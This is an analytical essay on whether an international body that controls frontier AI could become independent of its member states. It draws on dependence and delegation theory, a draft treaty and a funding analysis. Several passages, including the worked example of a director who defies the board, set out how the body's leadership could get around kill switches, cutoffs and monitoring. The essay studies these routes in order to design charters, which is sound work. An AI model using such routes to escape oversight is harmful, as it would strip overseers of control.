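# Whether controlling frontier AI would free an international body from dependence on its member states

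## What international bodies need from states

States create international organizations by treaty to carry out shared tasks. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, runs particle accelerators. The states that join the treaty, called members, send representatives to an assembly or board that sets policy and approves the budget. A secretariat of permanent staff under an executive head does the daily work. The organization is a legal person separate from its members, so it can own property, sign contracts and employ people. But it has no territory, taxpayers or police of its own, so it depends on what its members provide.

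Some researchers have proposed an international organization that would build or control frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Other international organizations ask for contributions and need officials, but this one (the "AI body") could perhaps sell services and use machines instead. It might then no longer need its members, and its managers could stop listening to them.

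Lawyers discuss this relation as a question of autonomy. *Balancing Act* (2025), an essay by the lawyer Lucas Nunes on Völkerrechtsblog, draws on the legal scholar Tarcisio Gazzini, for whom autonomy depends on how far members can influence an organization's work, or even prevent it from working. Nunes compares autonomy and members' control to the two sides of a seesaw. Autonomy comes in degrees and has several dimensions, including financial, administrative and political ones. An organization can be free in one respect and dependent on its members in another, so it makes sense to look separately at each thing that states supply.

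### Money, staff, enforcement and legitimacy

Most international organizations get their money from two kinds of payment. Assessed contributions are dues that each member must pay under the organization's treaty, and a member in arrears can lose its vote. Voluntary contributions are payments that a donor can stop without legal consequence. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight office, warned in 2007 that voluntary funding could drop suddenly and could shift an agency's priorities towards those of its donors.

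Dues are safer, but only while the large payers choose to pay them. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly sets the budget by a two-thirds vote. In 1986 the United States announced that it would withhold part of its dues until the budget procedure changed, and the committee that reviews the UN's programmes then made consensus its formal practice. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the United States applied the same pressure again in 2025, when it announced that it would leave the WHO, withheld money meant for the UN Human Rights Council and began reviewing its payments to every international organization. US dues make up 22 percent of the UN's regular budget. At the WHO, members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth below the $5.3 billion first planned.

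Staff come from the member states too, and governments care who they are. The head of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, is always an American, which Nunes's essay connects with the US share of its voluntary funding. An AI body would compete for much scarcer staff. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is broad enough to include a French researcher who has spent a career in California, but it still means that many governments have some claim on people an AI body would want to hire.

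International bodies depend on states most plainly for enforcement. A treaty body's decisions take effect when national officials act on them. The UN has no army, and its peacekeeping soldiers belong to national forces. In AI, one of the strongest enforcement tools is control over exports of advanced chips, which a few governments hold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies in the world, whereas each of the goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Having so few suppliers makes a ban practicable, but it also makes the ban depend on the governments under which those companies operate. Such a government can change course quickly, as a case in Chesterman's review essay on global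 AI governance, *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), illustrates. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the export of certain advanced AI models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips.

Legitimacy, the least tangible of the four, is the acceptance by governments and the public that a body has the right to decide. Formally, it starts with consent, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. For AI, that consent is limited so far. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the wealthy democracies of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred others had joined none.

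When a large member leaves, an international body loses at once several of the things it needs from states. The WHO lost both funding and the consent of a government whose cooperation matters in an epidemic when the US left.

### What the leadership could do with frontier AI

A developer trains a frontier AI system by running a vast number of calculations on specialized chips, often for months. This produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the system. The weights are a file that a thief or an insider can copy. Compute, meaning the chips and the data centres that house them, is bulky and expensive, and it always stands on some state's territory. Belfield projected that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Ownership of compute is concentrated, with Abecassis and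 colleagues putting the US share of the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent.

The leadership of an AI body, meaning its executive head and senior managers, might carry on after the board votes to stop a training run or dismiss the head. It might also start a project without the board's knowledge. In an ordinary organization, the money would then run out, the staff would leave, and national officials would ignore the head's instructions. The question is whether control of frontier AI could make up for these losses, and for how long.

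Two related dangers need different remedies. The members might agree to use the AI body against countries outside it, in which case the leadership would be doing what its members want. Or one member, perhaps with a few allies, might take over the body and turn it against the rest, which is known as capture. A charter that guards against one danger can easily increase another. Giving one strong government full command of the data centres would keep the leadership obedient, but it would also complete the capture. If no government could control the leadership, the body would be safe from capture, but its leaders would be accountable to no one.

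### The kinds of body that people have proposed

Some proposals would have the AI body license and inspect. Belfield describes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. Governments would regulate the AI companies on their own soil, and the agency would check that they did so and certify those that passed. A second agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would enforce certification by barring uncertified states from importing advanced chips. The agency's leadership would hold inspection reports and the power to certify, but it would own no frontier AI and would depend on the exporting states to block the chips.

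Other proposals would have the body build AI itself. Belfield also sketches a joint development partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would begin with a pilot project, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The multinational partnership that Abecassis and colleagues want would also develop AI, but its members would be "bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources. Their case rests on fixed costs, which a group can share but a single mid-sized economy could hardly sustain. They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. They advise the partnership to rely as little as possible on compute that outsiders own or host, because rented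 capacity would become a weakness over time. Even so, they concede that it would probably need much more investment to keep pace with the leaders.

CERN is often suggested as a model for an international AI developer, although Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that a "CERN for AI" might be most useful if it arranged for researchers to access and test other people's systems. Chatham House also traces CERN's appeal to its founding convention, which gives it intergovernmental status, legal immunities and money directly from governments. These insulate it from political pressure more than any national laboratory. An AI body with a similar convention would have the same insulation, which benefits physicists at CERN but would also protect an AI body's leadership if it fell out with member states.

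Dependence is harder to judge for the joint developer than for an inspectorate, because the developer's leadership would have access to the weights and the compute. An inspectorate would be more like existing organizations.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, private companies develop and control frontier AI, and no intergovernmental organization does either. According to Chesterman, a few firms largely decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, and most international commitments on AI are non-binding. When UN members discussed new institutions at a summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The summit did produce an International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in July 2026.

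The closest thing to a joint developer is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory launched on 2 December 2026 by the European Commission and seven states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland). It starts with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night, less than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. The laboratory's legal entity still needed approval at the launch, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as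 the expected start of operations. Its stated purpose is long-term open research, and if it does become a frontier developer, that will take some years and many billions of euros more.

Governments have been asking for rules, inspection and channels of communication. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It invites UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. Such an institution would be close to Belfield's agency, but without the chip ban. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) highlights the absence of the United States and China. In November, governments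 acknowledged in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone.

In the most prominent initiative, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026 that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None would create a body that owns AI. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the effort needs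 both the United States and China to take part.

The United States and China have so far preferred to deal with each other directly. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI by November, though *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China also hosts the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). China's premier, Li Qiang, had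 proposed it a year earlier as a forum for cooperation and common rules.

### The draft treaty

There is no joint developer to study, so the most useful substitute is a detailed design. In January 2026 Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note with a plain-English treaty in its appendix. The note defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It describes itself as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, but it is precise enough to test, which few other proposals are.

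Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" is modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s. It would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Forethought admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible start.

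Members would pay in and receive equity, which would determine their votes. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries "in good standing", roughly those that neither train frontier AI on their own nor attack members, would share 10 percent. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no vote. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the organization's approval. That threshold is about 50 times the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The organization would own the resulting AI but contract one or more companies to build it, and the note names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.

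Several of the safeguards in the body of the note are missing from the treaty text in its appendix, so a drafter who worked from the appendix alone would leave them out.

| Term | Proposal in the note | Treaty text in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority of votes | Same |
| Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights | Two-thirds majority, plus agreement from two-thirds of the founding members | Two-thirds of votes only |
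| Location of compute | Half in the United States, the rest in other founding countries | Half on US territory, half on the territory of one or more founding members |
| Kill switches in the data centres | Leaders of every founding member have access | Absent |
| Model weights | Encrypted and divided among the founding members; two-thirds of them must agree to unlock | Absent |
| Executive head and senior staff | Absent | Absent |

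The last row matters most here. The treaty's section on management is a single sentence, which says that the organization contracts companies to develop AGI. Neither the note nor the treaty provides for a director, or for anyone to appoint, supervise or dismiss one. Somebody would still have to run the organization between board meetings, and the companies' executives would have much of the daily control.

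Forethought explains both the kill switches and the divided weights as a guard against defection by the United States, for example if Washington took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. The US government has police, soldiers and half of the chips on its own soil. The AI body's leadership has none of these, but it would probably have the staff who install the switches, maintain the encryption and operate the unlocked model every working day. Safeguards that keep Washington out might also stop these insiders, or the insiders might be able to get around them, so the design has to be tested separately against that threat.

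One term in the treaty text does constrain the organization's leadership. The constraints on the AI's design, which only a two-thirds vote could settle, include a rule that it must not be loyal to any single country or person, so a director could not lawfully commission an AI that served the director alone. Whether the finished system complied with the rule would depend on how the contractor's engineers had trained it and on whether anyone outside the organization could check.

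## How to measure who depends on whom

Whether member states could stop a disobedient leadership depends on what the leadership needs from them and how easily it could get that elsewhere. The sociologist Emerson (1962) gave a general account of such relations in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. For example, a government may be able to dictate to a small neighbour but have no power over the bank that lends it money.

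### Power and dependence

In this theory, B depends on A more when B has a stronger need for something that A can provide, and less when B can get it from others, counting the cost of switching. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Power here means how much of B's resistance A could overcome if it tried. It shows only when A demands something that B does not want to give, so it can stay hidden for years. If a leadership did as its board asked for ten years without conflict, the members would learn little about whether they could force it to obey.

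The same equation applies in the other direction, and each side can have power over the other. An AI body's leadership could gain power by reducing the body's dependence on its members or by increasing their dependence on it. A body funded entirely by dues could still become hard to discipline if its members' hospitals and tax offices ran on its AI.

Emerson listed four ways in which the weaker party can restore the balance. It can want less of what the stronger party offers, find other sources, make itself more attractive to the stronger party, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. In one of his examples, a town has a single lender and many home builders. A second lender would weaken the first even if the builders didn't cooperate. If no second lender comes, the builders have to bargain as a bloc, because otherwise the lender can turn one away and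 deal with the next. An international body's leadership that used AI to replace what member states supply would be finding other sources, while the member states would mostly have to rely on forming a coalition.

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed these ideas into what became resource dependence theory, which holds that whoever controls something an organization needs and cannot get elsewhere has power over it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, three factors determine dependence: the importance of the resource, discretion over its allocation, and how concentrated control of it is.

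Importance is about how critical a resource is. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains that a resource is critical if its absence would endanger the organization's ability to function, even if it makes up a tiny part of total costs. Cooling water costs a data centre little compared with its chips, but a water-cooled centre would soon shut down without it. Discretion is about who actually decides whether a resource is provided and how it is used. A treaty that makes dues compulsory takes some discretion away from the members, at least on paper, and a donor that earmarks its gift takes some away from the leadership. Concentration is about how many suppliers the organization can turn to.

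Organizations also try to escape dependence. According to Nienhüser, they can comply with a demand, evade it, develop other sources, or try to dominate whoever controls them. A supplier whose demand is met will probably make another. An organization can evade a demand by pretending it has already met it, which would be easier for a leadership whose work few outsiders understood. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, order the usual tactics by how much they constrain the organization, from finding a second supplier, through forming alliances and giving the supplier a board seat, to merging. They also mention growing too big to fail as a tactic.

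Forethought's draft treaty uses the board-seat tactic from the start by giving equity and votes to the four founding members that are essential to chipmaking. Those governments would then have a stake in the body's survival, and the body would have to listen to them. But the treaty has no rule for appointing a director, and Pfeffer and Salancik considered the choice of top executives the main way that outsiders who control resources exert their power.

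### How well the theory fits international organizations

Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed on the whole, but says it does not specify when an organization will comply and when it will evade. Davis and Cobb are more critical of the original tests, which used averages for whole industries. One reported pattern concerned companies that share directors with their competitors, which US law has banned since 1914. It probably arose because the industry categories were so broad that makers of drugs, soap and paint counted as competitors.

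Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book up to 2011. Most cited it only in passing, as a general reference on power or the organizational environment. Studies that tested specific hypotheses, for instance on mergers and joint ventures, largely supported them. But researchers had mostly neglected what Wry and colleagues consider the theory's most distinctive idea, that an organization's suppliers want different and often incompatible things. An AI body would normally face such conflicting demands from its member governments. Its leaders could satisfy one government at another's expense, or cite the disagreement as a reason to obey neither.

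There are fewer tests on international organizations. Grigorescu's *Applying Organisation Theory to the Study of Interactions among International Organisations* tests whether money, expertise and prestige explained which of about forty organizations worked together on joint projects through a UN development fund. The partners in these projects mostly pooled or exchanged money, while those in an earlier study of anti-corruption work mostly pooled or exchanged expertise. Both studies cover dealings between organizations, so they bear only indirectly on dealings with member states. But they suggest that the most important resource varies by field, and that a drafter should not assume it will be money.

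Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, come closer to measuring dependence on members. They followed six organizations from their founding to 2015. One scale measured how free each was to hire without members' approval, and another counted the kinds of income its rules allowed, such as compulsory dues, fees, private gifts and taxes. They compared these scores with each organization's actual staff and income. The rules predicted income poorly. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had wider rights to raise funds than the European Union, but its income was $84 million, compared with the EU's $28.2 billion. An organization's number of tasks and its policy field predicted income better.

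A drafter therefore has to look at what an organization receives as well as what its charter permits. Income alone can mislead, because an organization can be rich and still dependent if three governments supply all the money. It also matters how freely the organization can spend that money. The International Monetary Fund had the largest income of the six, but lending rules prevented it from spending the full amount.

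### Delegation and agency slack

Political scientists often describe member states as principals, who delegate a task, and an international organization as their agent, which carries it out. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke. By this definition, if an AI body's members had a legal right to take back the model weights and data centres but no practical means of doing so, they would in effect have given their authority away.

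Agency slack occurs when an agent acts in ways its principals do not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking, in which the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, in which it shifts policy towards its own preferences. Slippage is the more worrying kind for an AI body. Principals try to prevent slack by screening candidates before appointing them, monitoring their work, and imposing sanctions such as budget cuts or dismissal. The agent's autonomy is the freedom it has left after these controls.

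Autonomy is easy to confuse with discretion, which principals grant on purpose when they set a goal and leave the method open. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion to choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. An AI body's engineers could likewise have broad technical freedom and still be tightly controlled, if someone competent watched how they used it.

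Disagreement among the principals weakens their control. Suppose, for example, that nine members have one vote each and differ on how long the body should test a new model before release. The first wants one month, the second wants two, and so on up to nine, and each prefers periods closer to its own choice. The leadership picks a period, and the board can replace it by vote.

- If five votes are enough, the leadership can safely pick only five months. From any other starting point, at least five members would vote to move towards the middle.
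- If the board needs six votes, anything from four to six months is safe.
- If it needs all nine, anything from one to nine months is safe.

If all nine members had wanted five months, the leadership would have had no freedom under any of these rules. Its freedom grows as the members disagree more and as the majority they need to overrule it gets larger.

The effect reverses when the leadership needs a vote before it can act. Under the draft treaty, deploying a model takes a two-thirds majority, so a divided board would block the release. Dismissing a head for misconduct would presumably be an ordinary decision, which needs only a simple majority. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, could defeat any such motion, so a leadership that kept US support could not be dismissed even if all the other members voted for it.

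Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences diverge, so such a body might never be created, or might start with a few like-minded members. They are otherwise fairly optimistic. They think effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one, and that international organizations resemble national bureaucracies, which politicians control with varying success.

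### Capable agents and independent procedures

Principal-agent theory treats control mainly as a problem of information, because the agent knows things that its principals do not. Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl argue in *Competence versus control* that power is a more basic problem. An agent with scarce expertise or operational capacity is hard to control even when its principals know what it is doing, because it can create benefits they want and trouble they fear. Tight control also limits what the agent can achieve, so whoever governs through such an agent has to trade competence against control.

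Under the draft treaty, member states would depend on the organization, which would in turn depend on the companies it hired to build AGI. If the organization's board were unhappy with its contractor, it might find only two or three other companies in the world able to take over, and switching could take many months.

*More control-less agency slack?* (Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein, 2024) challenges the assumption that tighter control always makes agency slack less likely, and points to differences among the agents. This is a reason to ask how an AI body's leaders would react to each new control before adding it to the charter.

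All these accounts assume an agent with aims of its own. Gehring (2023), in *International Organizations as Group Actors*, argues that an organization can become independent of its members even if it has hardly any staff and the members' representatives make every decision. An organization is independent in this sense if it forms beliefs, sets goals, decides and acts differently from the sum of what its members would do separately. Expert committees produce shared findings, earlier decisions create criteria for later ones, and representatives end up applying those criteria instead of bargaining for what their governments want.

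For example, an organization's three members have to adopt a climate measure if it is both technically feasible and suited to the organization's goal. Member A considers it feasible but unsuitable, member B considers it suitable but not feasible, and member C considers it both feasible and suitable.

| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it feasible? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
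| Does it serve the goal? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the member want it? | No | No | Yes | No |

The measure fails two to one in a straight vote. If the members vote on each criterion separately, both pass two to one, and the organization adopts a measure that most of its members oppose. The same could happen in an AI body that had to release every model that passed its safety tests and served an agreed purpose.

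Gehring finds the greatest independence where a specialized committee draws on information from outside the membership and then applies detailed criteria. If an AI body's own models ran the tests and wrote the analyses, members would have even less influence over the facts they voted on. The leadership would gain only if it could shape what those models reported. Gehring deliberately leaves out secretariats and so does not estimate how much a leadership could exploit such procedures. The procedures also work only as long as the members keep taking part.

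### Where the theories disagree

AI could make an international body richer and its work harder to monitor. Both would probably happen at once, but considering them separately shows how the theories differ.

Suppose first that the body earns a fortune while its members can see everything it does. According to resource dependence theory, the members can no longer control it through funding, and power has passed to whoever supplies what is still scarce, perhaps the states that provide land and electricity. Those suppliers need not be members. According to principal-agent theory, the members have lost one sanction but keep control if they can still dismiss the body's head and revoke its mandate. Abbott and his co-authors would doubt that the members would use these powers, because doing so would risk the benefits that made the body rich.

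If the body is still funded by dues but its research becomes too fast and technical for inspectors to follow, it remains as dependent on its members as before and will probably obey any demand they can verify. Under principal-agent theory this is the more dangerous case, because members cannot punish slack they do not notice. On Gehring's account, the board could keep voting and believe it was in charge while the body's own analyses had already settled most questions.

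These differences affect what a charter should include. Inspection helps members who lack information, but not those who already know what is happening and could not bear the consequences of intervening. If members keep control of one essential input, they can stop the body, but they still have to know when to do so.

The evidence also comes from organizations that grew slowly. Heldt and Schmidtke record that the staff of the European institutions grew about sixteenfold over some six decades, from 2,141 to 34,705. An AI body could multiply its working AI systems by sixteen in the time it takes to install more chips. Speed therefore matters for an AI body, but these theories mostly leave it out.

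### The four questions

For each resource an AI body needs, its charter's drafters can ask whether the members could jointly withhold it in time and without losing more than they would accept.

Members can withhold a resource only if the body's leadership cannot get it elsewhere, whether by buying it from a company or a non-member or by having AI produce it. Members must also be able to decide whether the resource is supplied. A government cannot easily cut off access to chips that the body has already bought and received from a private firm.

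A single input that passes this test can be enough to control the whole body, but several governments may share control of that input. If the body can manage with any k of its n suppliers, n − k + 1 of them must refuse in order to stop it. With five suppliers, any one of which is sufficient, all five must refuse. If each were 90 percent likely to join a cutoff and decided independently, all five would join only 59 percent of the time. Real governments watch each other, which may make a joint cutoff easier, but each also has a reason to keep supplying, because the last remaining supplier can demand almost anything in return. If the body needs all five, any one of them can stop it. The suppliers then don't need to act together, but each has a veto it can use for blackmail.

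Timing can defeat a cutoff that every supplier supports. The members succeed only if

time to notice + time to agree + time until the shortage bites < time the leadership needs

The last term is the time the leadership would need to finish what it is doing or find another supplier, whichever is shorter. Reserves, long notice periods and boards that meet twice a year all lengthen the left-hand side. Faster AI shortens the right-hand side, but governments still deliberate at their usual speed.

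Finally, cutting off the body also hurts its members. Their threat to withhold something is believable only if carrying it out would hurt them less than the leadership's disobedience would. The more the body does for its members, the more a cutoff hurts them, and it seldom hurts them all equally.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical AI body with ten members, the board dismisses the director, who refuses to leave and continues a training run the board has ordered stopped. The run needs four more months. The members take a month to notice and another to agree on a response, which leaves two months for the response to work.

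The body has six months of financial reserves. Its key engineers are on loan from four governments, which can recall them. It has data centres in two member states, and either centre could finish the run alone. The host states' police guard both centres, which draw electricity from the public grid. Three members support the director, and none of them hosts a centre, contributes a large share of the money or lends engineers.

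The table applies the four questions to two cases, AI as it was in late 2026 and AI that does all cognitive and physical work. In the second case, the body owns enough robots to guard its sites but still buys its electricity.

| Resource | Who must withhold it | AI of late 2026 | AI that does all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Three largest payers | Too late: reserves outlast the run | Cannot withhold: outside customers pay |
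| Engineers | Four governments | Passes all four | Cannot withhold: AI does their work |
| Guards | Both host states | Passes all four | Cannot withhold: robots guard the sites |
| Electricity | Both host states | Passes all four | Too costly: members' hospitals and offices run on the body's AI |
| Recognition of the director's authority | All ten members | Not together: three refuse | Not together: three refuse |

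With the AI of late 2026, the members would win. They could recall the engineers, order the guards to let a new director in, or switch off the power. Withholding money, the method states have used most often against international organizations, would fail because the body could draw on its reserves. It would work if the charter capped reserves at six weeks, since the money would then run out after three and a half months.

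With AI that does all work, no resource passes all four questions, but some failures would be easier to repair than others. If most of the outside customers were companies in member states, governments could forbid them to buy, and members could again withhold money. Electricity fails only because the members cannot do without the AI it powers. If hospitals and offices had a second source of AI, members could again threaten to cut the power, but this would help only if the run still took four months. If better AI shortened the run to six weeks, a power cut would come too late, because the members would still need two months to notice and agree.

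The column showing who must act matters as much as the answers. Once robots had replaced the engineers and guards, electricity would be the only physical input the body still needed from its members, and two of the ten members, the hosts, would control it. The other eight would depend on the hosts to restrain the director, and if either host sided with the director, it could keep the run going.

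## Could the body pay for itself?

In the last example, members could no longer use funding to control the AI body once outside customers were paying its bills. Companies already sell access to frontier AI for tens of billions of dollars a year, and an AI body might do the same. Whether that income would be enough depends just as much on the body's costs, because a frontier developer has to pay for its next model while still selling the current one.

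### The self-financing ratio

A ratio can show how far a body could manage without its members' money in a given quarter or year:

self-financing ratio = (income + borrowing that members do not guarantee) ÷ (operating costs + cost of the next generation)

Income means payments from customers, so dues and gifts do not count. Operating costs include salaries, electricity and rented compute. The cost of the next generation covers the training runs and data centres for the model that will replace the current one, excluding anything already counted as an operating cost. The ratio excludes loans that members guarantee, because members could refuse the guarantee. If the ratio is at least 1, the body can replace its own model without contributions; otherwise it needs members, investors or reserves to fill the gap. Borrowing raises the ratio but must be repaid, so it helps to calculate the ratio with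 and without it.

The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its accounts to sell shares to the public in November 2026. It took in $17.0 billion and spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table leaves out borrowing and new data centres.

| Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Revenue ÷ expenses |
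|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 0.46 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 0.74 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 1.09 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 0.97 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated the 2025 figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. The first-quarter figures are derived from half-year totals in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

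Anthropic's third-quarter expenses included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, revenue would have been 1.09 times expenses. Anthropic also reports an adjusted margin of 15 percent, which excludes both those charges and pay in shares, and would put revenue at about 1.18 times expenses. An AI body probably could not exclude part of its engineers' pay in this way, because it would have to pay them in cash.

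The calculation changes when it includes new data centres. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front (*The finances of AI*). The next table, in billions of dollars, multiplies Anthropic's third-quarter figures by four and adds the cost of new capacity.

| New capacity in one year | Income plus borrowing | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
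| None | 67.8 | 70.1 | 0.97 |
| One gigawatt, paid in cash | 67.8 | 108.1 | 0.63 |
| One gigawatt, 13 percent borrowed | 72.8 | 108.1 | 0.67 |
| One gigawatt, all borrowed | 105.8 | 108.1 | 0.98 |
| Four gigawatts, paid in cash | 67.8 | 222.1 | 0.31 |

Outside forecasters expected Anthropic to add roughly four gigawatts during 2026, going by Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic rents most of its compute, so the owners pay for the buildings and chips and recover the money over several years. An AI body that rented would also look better on this measure than one that built its own data centres, even with the same machines.

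On these figures, a body as successful as Anthropic could roughly cover its running costs from sales, but it would need outside funding to expand. Few governments have given an international organization money on that scale. At the third-quarter rate of about $190 million a day, the WHO's entire budget for 2026 and 2027 would cover 22 days of Anthropic's spending. The UN's regular budget for 2026, about $3.5 billion, would cover 18 days, and the public and private money promised so far to the European Future AI Initiative would cover less than two weeks.

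### Start-up, growth and maturity

A new AI body would have nothing to sell, so its first capital would have to come from states or markets. Estimates of the cost of entering the field keep rising. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected a leading computing cluster to cost more than $20 billion by 2028. Belfield's 2024 projection that a leading training run would need 5 gigawatts in 2030 implies a cost of about $190 billion at Epoch AI's May 2026 price per gigawatt, or $220 billion at Epoch AI's earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

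Investors can supply sums of this size. Anthropic (2026) announced gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion from its share sale and a private placement with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The buyers got little control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust elects most of the board, and the shares the seven companies bought normally carry no votes. An AI body that sold shares on similar terms could stop relying on its members' treasuries without having to obey investors instead. Forethought's draft treaty already partly allows this, since companies could buy equity but would get no vote.

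But these investors were buying into a business with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. A new AI body would have only a treaty and some plans, so most investors would probably want its founding governments to put money in first. The members would therefore have the most financial power before the first product goes on sale, and they should settle the budget rules then.

Starting up may also cost the body less than the price of data centres suggests, if someone else owns them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and was close to making a profit after using up only about $10 billion of it. It needed so little because cloud companies and their lenders had paid for the hardware.

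The growth phase begins when the body has customers but spends more than they pay. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, nearly as much as its entire revenue that year. Its total spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold a year.

Borrowing financed much of this expansion (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, yet lenders provided nearly $50 billion for the programme. The largest piece was $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the chips, agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of that. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected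 $4.5 billion carries 8.5 percent.

Broadcom's promise accounts for somewhat less than the full gap of 2.75 percentage points, because the protected lenders are also first in line for repayment. Even the full gap would add only $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. An AI body whose members refused to guarantee its loans could probably afford the higher interest, but it is less clear that anyone would lend it the whole sum without a guarantee. If a supplier gave the guarantee instead, the body's leadership would depend on that supplier.

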